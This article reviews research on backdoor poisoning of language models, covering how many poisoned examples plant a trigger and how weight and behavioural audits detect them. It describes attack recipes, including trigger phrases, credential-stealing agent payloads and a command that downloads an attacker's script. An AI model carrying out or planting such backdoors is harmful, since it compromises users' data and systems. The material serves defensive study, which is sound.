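# How the frequency of a planted trigger affects its detectability by different auditing methods

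## What is a planted trigger, and what does it mean for one to be rare?

A backdoor, which some researchers call a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular feature. That feature is the trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a visual pattern or a topic, and the behaviour it switches on is the payload. An attacker usually plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that pair the trigger with the payload, so that the model learns the link along with its ordinary task. Tianyu Gu and two colleagues described the attack on image classifiers in 2017 under the name BadNets. Others have since applied it to language models, where the attacker may control a few public web pages, or may fine-tune an existing model (train it further on new data) and upload the result.

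An auditor has to decide whether a model contains a backdoor, usually without knowing the trigger. "Rare" has several meanings here, and the same trigger can be rare in one sense and common in another. A trigger planted with a handful of examples might be harder to find than one planted with thousands, but a handful may also be too few to plant anything.

### A small backdoor

In a simple example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained a small open language model to answer questions about capital cities. Users often add a guess, and the model learns to give the correct answer regardless, such as "Lima" when someone asking about Peru suggests Quito. On a fraction of the training examples, however, Khilar put "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the guess. The finished model corrects wrong guesses in ordinary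 use but accepts them when the prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:".

The attack success rate (ASR) of such a model is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Here, it is the share of 96 triggered test questions on which the model follows the wrong guess. A working backdoor has an ASR near 1.00. Clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger, and in Khilar's models it stayed at about 0.88. An attack that lowered clean accuracy would be of little use, because the model's owner would notice.

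Neither number measures how precisely the model has learned the trigger. Leakage is payload behaviour on inputs that lack the exact trigger phrase, and it matters to an auditor because it gives a tester more ways to find the backdoor by chance. Khilar also trained the model on decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which share a word with the trigger but are paired with honest answers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured the same property as near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger that do not produce the payload.

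### Four senses of frequency

The poison count is the absolute number of training examples that carry both the trigger and the payload, and the poison rate is that number divided by the size of the training set. Khilar's training set held 12 examples for each of 171 facts, or 2,052 in all, and the trigger stood on 12.5% of them. That makes a poison count of roughly 256. The model went through the data six times, so it met a poisoned example some 1,540 times, which is a third way of counting. The fourth is the base rate of the trigger, meaning how often it turns up in ordinary use or in an auditor's test inputs. For "Quartz ledger:" in front of a geography question, the base rate must be close to zero. So this trigger was common in training and all but absent everywhere else. (In some papers on image backdoors, "frequency" means spatial frequency, how finely a pattern varies across a picture,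 which is a different matter.)

The same count of poisoned documents gives different rates in training sets of different sizes. Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch with 250 poisoned documents, which taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At an average of 1,680 tokens (word pieces) each, the documents totaled 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Both models acquired the backdoor, although the rate was more than twenty times lower for the larger one.

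*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse case, in which a trigger can have a high rate but too low a count to work. The study fine-tuned an agent, a model that issues commands to other software, to send out a user's credentials. Across 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, although 750 examples made up 49% of the data in the smallest training sets. In both studies, the count predicted success better than the rate did.

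Exposure is easy to overlook because papers seldom state it. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) planted backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small files of low-rank weight changes that adapt a frozen base model. The training set had 546 clean examples and up to 50 poisoned ones. Training ran for 200 steps of 16 examples, or 3,200 presentations. With 25 poisoned examples, each appeared five or six times, for about 140 exposures in total. A single pass over the same files would have the same poison count but a much smaller dose, meaning the amount of poisoned training a model receives. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) use "training intensity" for how strongly a model fits the poisoned examples, and name poison rate, learning rate (the size of each training update) and number of passes as its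 main determinants.

Unlike the dose, which is set in the training run, a trigger's base rate depends on where the model is used or tested, and it can be measured on real text. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, counted words in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. "The" occurs in 93% of the English rounds, "dormant" in 0.19% and "petrichor" in 0.004%. They chose "dormant" as a trigger, partly because such an uncommon word would seldom set off the backdoor by accident, and planted it at poison rates from 5% upwards. At 5%, the trigger was about 26 times as frequent in training as in the chat logs. A tester who drew a thousand WildChat rounds at random would expect about two to contain "dormant", but would have to draw about 24,000 to expect one containing "petrichor".

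*BadNL* (2020) describes a trade-off for attackers choosing a trigger word. A frequent word is hard to spot as a trigger, but it also occurs in clean examples, where it confuses the model and causes the payload to appear when the attacker did not intend it. A trigger's base rate can also change over time. Pallakonda and colleagues planted a backdoor that responds to a 2026 date in the instructions that open a conversation. This trigger never appears in tests run with earlier dates, but it appears in every dated conversation from 1 January 2026.

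Some attackers also train on examples that contain the trigger without the payload, to teach the model when not to act on the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), explains that the test team of TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme on hidden manipulation of AI models, often did this with image classifiers. In such a training set, the trigger occurs more often than the poison count suggests. Zhang and colleagues accordingly define the poison rate by examples that contain both the trigger and the malicious behaviour.

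### What the auditor holds

An auditor who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples. Few buyers of a model have that data, so TrojAI concentrated on inspecting models after training. Someone who downloads an open model has its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and may also have a clean reference, such as the base model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned. Subtracting the reference's weights from the suspect model's gives the weight difference, which contains exactly what the fine-tuning changed. Khilar's auditor has the suspect model's weights, the base model and at least five clean fine-tunes of that base, and never runs the suspect model.

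Others can only send queries. In the main setting of *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), the auditor has no weights but can query both the suspect model and its base model and see the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A second setting adds the weights and internal states of both models. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), the auditor sees only the label that a text classifier returns and, on request, its explanation. This auditor knows neither the trigger nor the poison rate, and decides only whether to accept one incoming text. During an attack, that text contains the trigger, so the auditor has the trigger available to inspect even if it rarely appears in inputs overall. Someone who audits a whole model in advance must either find the trigger or detect the backdoor without it.

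Pallakonda and colleagues order their detection methods in the same practical way. Anyone running an agent can watch the commands it issues. But comparing the suspect model's weights with those of a benign twin requires training the twin by the same recipe, which is realistic for a large model repository but hardly for a private user.

Five families of method recur in this literature:

- Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, or in the weight difference, without running the suspect on any input.
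- Activation methods run the model and examine its activations, the vectors of internal values that it computes at each layer.
- Dictionary-feature methods pass those activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite them as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that some feature corresponds to the trigger.
- Trigger inversion searches by optimisation for an input that makes the suspect misbehave.
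- Black-box testing relies on prompts and outputs alone.

### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each model a score, and the auditor flags every model above some threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that are flagged. This rate changes with the threshold, so researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, also written AUC or ROC-AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned case above a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. TrojAI adopted it after trying cross-entropy, which penalised teams for badly calibrated probabilities even when their yes-or-no answers were right.

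Lelle's adapters illustrate both measures. They classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model, and the trigger, a reference to a numbered internet standard, makes them classify any prompt as harmless. Lelle's detector puts various phrases in front of hostile prompts and records how far the most effective phrase stands out from the average. Without any phrases resembling the trigger, it reached an AUROC of 0.908 on 30 poisoned and 4 clean adapters, meaning that the poisoned adapter scored higher in about 109 of the 120 possible pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter. At a threshold that flagged none of the clean adapters, it caught 25 of the poisoned ones.

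Testing four clean models gives only weak evidence that the false positive rate is zero. Khilar found that such a figure can easily mislead, because two of six clean models crossed the detection threshold after being trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. These false alarms came from the unfamiliar training recipe, and rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed both.

### Hard to find, or hardly there

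Lowering the dose of poisoned examples may leave the auditor fewer traces, but it also weakens the backdoor. In Lelle's first series of adapters, the attack success rate (ASR) was 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples, the same as with none, and 100% with 25. The adapter trained on five poisoned examples had an ASR of zero, and its detector score matched that of a clean adapter. Counting this as a missed detection would be a mistake, since the adapter had no working backdoor.

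The five poisoned adapters that the detector missed all had between 15 and 19 poisoned examples, a range in which the average ASR ran from 31% to 56%. The detector may have missed them because the trigger was rare in training or because it worked only about half the time. These data cannot separate the two explanations, because ASR varies with the number of poisoned examples. ASR also rose with the poison rate in *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a study of models that write Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. It averaged about 46% at a poison rate of 1% and 97% at 10%. A detector that does worse on the models poisoned at 1% may be responding to a half-learned backdoor.

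Reese and colleagues partly tested how much a backdoor's weakness alone affects detection. Their weak cases were models that TrojAI's test team had left out of the competition because the backdoors were too unreliable. Among question-answering models, the original entries had to score above 0.75 on a word-overlap measure of attack success, while most of the weak ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Detectors built for strong backdoors did nearly as well on the weak ones. The median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05, and the size of the fall had little to do with how good the detector had been. Results were less consistent in a round with larger language models, where every trigger in the original models worked more than 95% of the time. Four detectors had a perfect AUROC on those models, but their results on a dozen weaker ones varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly chance.

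So a weak backdoor can be hidden, but it isn't always. The experiment sorted models by ASR rather than dose, so it measures the effect of strength and provides only suggestive evidence about the effect of rarity. The sample of twelve models is also small.

A fair comparison of doses therefore has to report ASR beside every detection result, because a low-dose trigger counts as hard to find only if it still reliably produces the payload. Yan and colleagues came close to this design. They planted backdoors in text classifiers at poison rates of 3% and 0.5%, and in both cases stopped training once the ASR reached 70%. Final ASRs were between 75% and 98% at the higher rate and between 74% and 91% at the lower rate, with clean accuracy between 92% and 95% in both groups. A detector that fails on the lower-rate models has therefore missed a working backdoor. However, 70% was only a minimum, so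 the ASRs were not fully matched. For one trigger word, the ASR was 91% at the higher rate and 79% at the lower. Yan and colleagues also halved the learning rate when they cut the poison rate, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of fewer poisoned examples from that of less intense training.

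## How many poisoned examples does it take to plant a trigger?

The smallest number of poisoned documents that can install a working backdoor is also the smallest number an auditor has to be able to find. Earlier research on poisoned pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. If so, the number of poisoned documents has to grow with the training set, and large models become harder to attack. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data.

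### Pretraining with 100, 250 and 500 documents

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. For the two smaller sizes, they repeated the runs with half and with double the clean data. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

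Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. To measure the backdoor, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. They compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50, because the text had noticeably degraded by then.

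In a study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, no model learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of all four sizes learned it from 250. Anthropic's published curves show that with 250 documents, the final rise in perplexity was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, the final rise was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

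The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of those tokens, or about one in 620,000. For the smallest model, they made up about one in 29,000.

When the backdoor appeared is better evidence than the final scores. In the two largest models, the trigger began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the run contained 250 of them or 500. Poisoned documents were twice as frequent in the 500-document runs, so these counts would have differed if the rate determined when the trigger started working. The smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and that number stayed about the same when the clean data was halved or doubled.

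Model size and clean data grew together in the main series. Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset some of the dilution from the extra clean text. The half-data and double-data runs avoid this confound, but they cover only a fourfold range of data.

### What a count leaves out

At each training step, a model processes one batch of examples and adjusts its weights. To test whether the distribution of poisoned examples across batches matters, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate versions, and planted a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

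At a given density of poison within the poisoned batches, the model needed about the same number of poisoned examples even when clean batches in between diluted them fivefold. Denser batches required more poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data, so packing many examples into one update wastes some of them. In another test, with batches made up entirely of poison, the attack was strong after four updates, or about 4,100 poisoned examples at 1,024 per batch. Poisoned documents scattered across the web would be spread much more thinly across batches, so if this explanation is right, an attacker would need fewer of them.

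The fine-tuning experiments cover a wider range of clean data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the ASR for a given number of poisoned examples. They also planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The backdoor's ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

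"Near-constant" is the right description, because a weak dependence on dataset size remains. For Llama, with β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, they fitted this formula:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

For a fixed ASR, taking logarithms twice shows that the required number of poisoned examples, β, grows with log log n. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 multiplies log n by 5/3, which adds log(5/3) / log(1/0.86), or about 3.4, to β. The attacker therefore needs three or four more poisoned examples for a hundredfold increase in data. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas could fit the same points, so this is only a rough guide.

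The training recipe matters much more. Cutting GPT-3.5-turbo's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack success rate above 80% from 20 to 90. The choice of examples matters too. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), different poisoned sets of the same size gave attack success rates from 3% to 80% with the model, trigger, payload and clean data unchanged.

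Near the threshold, chance also affects how well the trigger works. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four of their credential-stealing agents on 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, changing only the random seed. Attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have spotted the difference by watching the loss.

The proportion of poisoned examples still affected leakage in that study. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of untriggered prompts, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. So clean examples helped confine the payload to prompts containing the trigger.

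### Why a rate alone is ambiguous

Many papers report only the poison rate. *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, the study of models that write Verilog, is typical. In its experiments, the average attack success rate rose from about 46% at a 1% poison rate to about 97% at 10%. Every run drew on the same pool of about 12,000 training pairs, so the number of poisoned examples also rose, from about 120 to about 1,200, and the results can't separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the number.

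If the dataset size is fixed, the number of poisoned examples and the poisoning rate rise in proportion, so finding out which one determines ASR requires at least two dataset sizes. With 24,000 pairs, for instance, 120 poisoned examples would make a rate of 0.5%. If ASR depends on the number, it should stay near 46%, but if it depends on the rate, the attacker would need 240 examples to reach 46% again. The Verilog experiment does not include that comparison, so its results are compatible with either explanation.

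### Fading under clean training

A backdoor can weaken if training continues on clean data. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on three different mixtures of poisoned and clean batches until the ASR was close to 100%, then continued on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR fell slowly, at a different speed for each mixture, and the curves for two of the mixtures crossed. So a high ASR at the end of poisoning doesn't reliably predict how long the backdoor will last, though three mixtures are too few to establish what determines this.

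Another run included five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, followed by clean text. The attack success rate declined roughly logarithmically, fast at first and then more slowly. Near-trigger accuracy, which the poisoning had lowered, recovered quickly. This is awkward for an auditor, because the model stopped reacting to similar phrases while it still reacted to the real trigger.

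Fine-tuning removed backdoors more thoroughly. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 subsequent clean examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples. Training directly against the payload was quicker still. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned from 90 or 180 poisoned examples to switch to German, and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the ASR to below 30%. A developer who doesn't know the payload can't target the training this precisely.

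### A backdoor that survives post-training

Those results suggested that ordinary post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant or agent, might remove poison that came from web text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with the Qwen3 architecture on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then trained each one, on clean data only, to operate a computer's command line. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

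One trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a victim's own request might include. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the file-path trigger had an attack success rate of 92.7% in the finished 4-billion-parameter agent. The rate was 92.0% after the first post-training stage, so the later stages did not weaken the trigger. For both figures, a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. The finished agent's success rate for single attempts was 50.9%.

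The wording of the poison made a large difference. The successful documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note describing a software change. When Hu and colleagues kept the poison rate the same but used transcripts of an assistant obeying the trigger, the attack success rate was only 3.2%.

They also tested lower poisoning rates, and the ASR was still above zero at 0.0005% of the corpus, or 2,500 documents. But these tests used the punctuation trigger, which was much weaker. Its ASR was 20.0% at a rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The 92.7% result came from a different backdoor, so these results do not show that a strong attack stays effective after a 200-fold cut in the poisoning rate.

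Further runs varied the number of poisoned documents across model sizes and used a larger corpus for each larger model. The table gives the final ASR for the punctuation trigger over 32 attempts, with the poison rate in brackets. Each cell comes from a single training run, and the last count is estimated from the documents' average length of about 200 tokens.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6B model, 15B tokens | 1.7B model, 40B tokens | 4B model, 100B tokens |
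|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% (0.0003%) | 0.0% (0.0001%) | not run |
| 2,500 | 0.1% (0.003%) | not run | 1.4% (0.0005%) |
| 50,000 | 0.6% (0.07%) | 20.8% (0.025%) | 0.8% (0.01%) |
| about 500,000 | not run | not run | 20.0% (0.1%) |

These results don't show whether the required number of poisoned examples stays constant as the corpus grows. The ASRs in the 50,000 row should be similar if a constant count were enough, or fall from left to right if the poisoning rate determined the ASR and model size made no difference. Neither pattern appears, but variation between seeds is large enough to explain much of this. Three 4-billion-parameter models with the same 0.1% poisoning ended with ASRs ranging from 3.8% to 20.0%.

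A backdoor can require more than 250 poisoned documents. That number failed in all five of Hu and colleagues' runs, including three with the file-path trigger. Document length may explain part of the difference from Souly and colleagues' results, since Hu and colleagues' 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth as many as Souly and colleagues' 250. The task was also harder, because the agent had to produce an exact command after several rounds of clean training, whereas the earlier models only had to produce gibberish straight after pretraining. The claim that the required number of documents stays nearly constant as clean data grows applies to a particular backdoor, and the number can differ widely between backdoors.

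### The floor and the auditor

Each backdoor therefore has a floor, a number of poisoned examples below which the model does not learn it. The floor was between 100 and 250 documents for gibberish in pretraining, between 10 and 25 examples for Lelle's adapters, and 750 examples or more for the credential-stealing agents. The floor for Hu and colleagues' agents is harder to place. An ASR of 1.4% over 32 attempts amounts to 0.07% of single attempts. That is dangerous if an agent meets the trigger thousands of times, but the backdoor is so unreliable that an auditor who fails to find it has not missed much.

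Once there are enough poisoned examples to plant a backdoor, their share of the training data gives little indication of how strong it is. A developer who keeps untrusted text below 0.001% of a large corpus may still admit several times the number of poisoned examples needed. Standard capability tests don't help either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

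The size of the corpus does affect how much an auditor inspecting the data has to read. Reading a random 1.2% of the documents gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned ones, however many clean documents there are. That sample would be about 140 million tokens for Souly and colleagues' smallest model and 3.1 billion for their largest. The auditor would also have to recognise the poisoned document, and a routine note about a software change is much easier to miss than a page that breaks into gibberish.

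## What changes when the same backdoor is planted at many doses?

One direct way to test whether a rarer trigger is harder to find is to plant the same backdoor many times, vary only the number of poisoned examples, and audit every copy the same way. Lelle did this with LoRA adapters, using between 0 and 50 poisoned examples and auditing the adapters' behaviour and weights separately. The study has a single author and covers a single classification task, and each comparison uses three or four clean adapters, so the exact thresholds matter less than how the results change with the dose.

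The base model is Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small open chat model. The adapters label hijack attempts INJECTION and all other prompts BENIGN. The trigger is the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites an internet standards document. Lelle made each poisoned example by copying a hijack prompt from the training data, putting the trigger in front and changing the label to BENIGN. The clean examples were the same in every training set, so the poison count and the poison rate rose together, as in the Verilog study.

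According to *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), attacks that leave the labels correct need at least 25 times as many poisoned examples as attacks that change them to reach a similar attack success rate. An attacker who wanted every poisoned example to have a correct label would probably need far more than 50.

### The dose curve

Lelle measured ASR on 60 hijack prompts, so each prompt changes it by 1.7 percentage points. The table shows a selection of doses. Where a dose has three adapters, they differ in random seed, and the last column gives the standard deviation across them.

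| Poisoned examples | Adapters | Mean ASR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.7% | |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0% | |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7% | |
| 15 | 3 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 18 | 3 | 45.6% | 13.9 points |
| 20 | 3 | 72.8% | 17.1 points |
| 22 | 3 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| 24 | 3 | 93.9% | 6.4 points |
| 25 | 1 | 100% | |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | |

Up to ten examples, the trigger had no measurable effect. Most of the rise came between 15 and 23 examples, where results also varied most across seeds. The dip between 20 and 22 examples is well within this variation.

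Lelle attributes the disagreement to the random choice of which hijack prompts to poison. This is plausible, since *Pick Your Poison* found large differences between poisoned sets of the same size. But the seed that chose the prompts also set the adapter's initial weights and the order of its training examples, so all three varied together. Clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 98% at every dose.

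### From one phrase to a family of phrases

To find out what the adapters had learned to respond to, Lelle put 42 prefixes in front of the hijack prompts and recorded how often each produced the label BENIGN. Some prefixes cited other RFCs, and others cited different standards in the same format, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1". Each column below describes one adapter.

| Prefix | 15 examples | 20 examples | 25 examples | 50 examples |
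|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFCs without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Other standards, with a section number | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Unrelated rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

With 20 poisoned examples, other RFC citations activated the backdoor half as often as the trigger did. With 50, they worked almost as well as the trigger, while citations of other standards worked only 17% of the time. Leaving out the section number made little difference. The high-dose adapters had in effect learned to respond to "RFC" and a number, although the poisoned examples contained only one distinct RFC citation.

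A tester who tried any RFC citation would see the payload almost every time at 50 examples, but on about one hijack prompt in six at 15 examples. At the lower dose, the tester could mistake the payload for ordinary error.

Lelle suggests that the model first comes close to memorising the phrase and later reorganises around "RFC", but has not confirmed this. A simpler explanation also fits the numbers. The model may respond to "RFC" from the start, with the exact trigger having a slightly stronger effect than its variants. That small difference would decide the outcome for many prompts while both effects are weak, but for few once both are strong enough to change the label of almost every prompt. The trigger would then look narrow at low doses only because the backdoor was weak. The variants' success relative to the trigger also did not rise steadily, going from 64% at 15 examples to 49% at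 20 and 92% at 25.

Raising the poison rate can narrow the range of inputs that activate a backdoor. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) describes backdoors meant to need two trigger words, one in the instruction and one in the text it applies to. In GPT-J-6B trained to label emotions, the instruction's trigger word alone set off the payload in 33% of tests at a poison rate of 1%, but in only 3.4% at 3%.

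That attack also trained the model to give the correct answer on counterexamples, which contained either one trigger word or both in the wrong places. The number of counterexamples rose with the amount of poison. When the attackers halved the counterexamples and kept the poison rate at 3%, the single word again set off the payload in 35% of tests. So the counterexamples, which Lelle did not use, seem to have kept the trigger narrow.

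Souly and colleagues saw no broadening in their fine-tuning experiments. Their trigger was three Latin-sounding words, and Llama's near-trigger accuracy stayed high at every poison count they tried. How much a backdoor broadens may therefore depend on whether its trigger contains one distinctive word that the variants share.

### Two behavioural scores

An auditor doesn't know the trigger, so Lelle's behavioural detector tries a fixed set of prefixes and summarises the results. If r(p) is the share of hijack prompts labelled BENIGN when prefix p comes first, the two scores are:

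mean_attack_rate = the average of r(p) over all prefixes

outlier_gap = the largest r(p) − mean_attack_rate

The full set has 21 prefixes: the trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other standards, five rare phrases and five claims of authority. For the adapter with 50 poisoned examples, the most effective prefix had a success rate of 1.00 and the average was 0.32, a gap of 0.68. For the adapter with 15, the highest rate was 0.28 and the average was 0.07, a gap of 0.21.

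A more realistic auditor would not have the trigger in the set. The next table shows the scores without it, first with the other RFC citations included and then with no RFC citations.

| Poisoned examples | Gap, RFCs included | Mean, RFCs included | Gap, no RFCs | Mean, no RFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 15 | 0.222 | 0.061 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
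| 20 | 0.448 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 25 | 0.718 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.711 | 0.289 | 0.277 | 0.073 |

Lelle presents the two scores as complementary, with outlier_gap sensitive to narrow, low-dose backdoors and mean_attack_rate sensitive to broad, high-dose ones. The table partly supports this. The outlier_gap is already large at 20 examples, while the mean_attack_rate jumps between 20 and 25 examples, when the backdoor spreads to other RFC citations.

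In practice, though, both scores detected the backdoor at the same doses. With RFC citations in the set, each score perfectly separated four clean adapters from 30 poisoned with 15 to 24 examples. Without the citations, outlier_gap missed the five low-dose adapters mentioned earlier, and mean_attack_rate, also set to flag no clean adapter, missed four in the same dose range. Lelle lists six adapters that at least one score missed, so both missed only three.

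At high doses, the detector still worked without RFC citations because the backdoor had spread slightly to citations of other standards. In the adapters with 25 and 50 examples, "as per ISO 27001 Annex A" changed the label of more than a third of the hijack prompts. The low-dose adapters mostly lacked this side effect of heavy poisoning.

A half-learned trigger can also mislead a detector designed for strong ones. STRIP, an older method, adds unrelated text to a triggered input and checks whether the output stays the same, assuming that a trigger fixes the output. Lelle tried it on three clean adapters and three with 15 poisoned examples. STRIP scored an AUROC of 0.0 because the poisoned adapters' outputs varied more than the clean ones' in every comparison.

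Lelle calls these poisoned adapters "saturated" and attributes the reversal to the task and the base model. But adapters with 15 examples had an average attack success rate of only 31%. Unless the count is a misprint, the trigger may have been too weak to determine the output. A random search for prefixes that produce the label BENIGN separated the same six adapters perfectly.

### A score from the weights

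The second audit never runs the model. For each weight matrix that it changes, a LoRA adapter stores two thin matrices, A and B, whose product BA is the change. Lelle's adapters change 196 matrices, seven in each of the model's 28 layers. For each of these modules, the size of the update is:

s = ‖BA‖ / √(number of rows × number of columns)

Here ‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so s is the root-mean-square change per weight. The score is the standard deviation of s across the 196 modules, and it measures how unevenly training changed the model. Computing it takes less than a second.

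On the same 34 adapters, this score reached an AUROC of 1.000. The highest clean score was 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and the lowest poisoned score was 1.062 × 10⁻⁴. Lelle picked the score from 19 candidates, but the result is unlikely to be luck, because a random ordering has only a 1 in 46,376 chance of ranking all four clean adapters lowest. Statistics that measured whether a few directions dominated each update did little better than chance.

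The next table shows the weight score and the ASR. The weight scores for 0, 15 and 20 examples are averages over four adapters, and the other values come from one adapter each.

| Poisoned examples | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 31% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Weight score (×10⁻⁴) | 1.043 | 1.060 | 1.101 | 1.113 | 1.079 | 1.085 | 1.111 | 1.133 |

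The score was highest at 50 examples, but it did not rise steadily. The adapter with 10 examples scored higher than the averages for 15 and 20, and about the same as the one with 25. Part of this unevenness is probably noise, since the four clean adapters differed by 0.028.

The adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples all scored above the highest clean adapter, so the weight audit would flag all three. Their ASRs were no higher than a clean adapter's, and the behavioural audit passed the adapter with five examples as clean. The two audits disagree because the weight score detected tampering with the training data that had not produced a working backdoor.

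Contradictory labels in the training data, rather than the trigger itself, may raise the score. Each poisoned example repeats a hijack prompt from the clean data with the opposite label, and fitting both could require larger changes to the weights. A control adapter trained on the same prompts with wrong labels and no trigger would help settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

An experiment on the adapter with 25 examples adds to the doubt. Each layer has attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. Poisoning enlarged the feed-forward updates by 1.9% to 2.9% on average and the attention updates by 0.4% to 1.4%. The largest increase was in the gate projection, a feed-forward matrix. Lelle then ran the poisoned adapter on 30 triggered prompts and replaced the outputs of one kind of matrix in four successive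 layers with those from a clean adapter.

Before any replacement, the ASR on these prompts was 73%. Replacing the gate projection's outputs lowered it to 10% at best. Replacing the outputs of the down projection, which writes the feed-forward result back into the model's main data stream, lowered it to 3%, although that matrix had grown less. Replacing the outputs of an attention matrix, used as a control, never lowered it below 47%. So the backdoor did not depend most on the weights that had changed most.

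Lelle recommends flagging an adapter if either the weight audit or the behavioural audit flags it. This rule works perfectly on the 34 adapters, because the weight score caught all six that the behavioural scores missed without RFC citations. But it also flags failed attacks, which an auditor may or may not want.

### Larger models and other adapter sizes

Qwen 2.5 7B, a larger model in the same family, learned the backdoor from fewer examples. Its average ASR over three seeds was 26% with five poisoned examples, 66% with seven, 85% with ten and 96% with 15. Larger models do not always need less poison, however. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* found that larger LLaMA models tended to need more than smaller ones, though its results at low doses were erratic.

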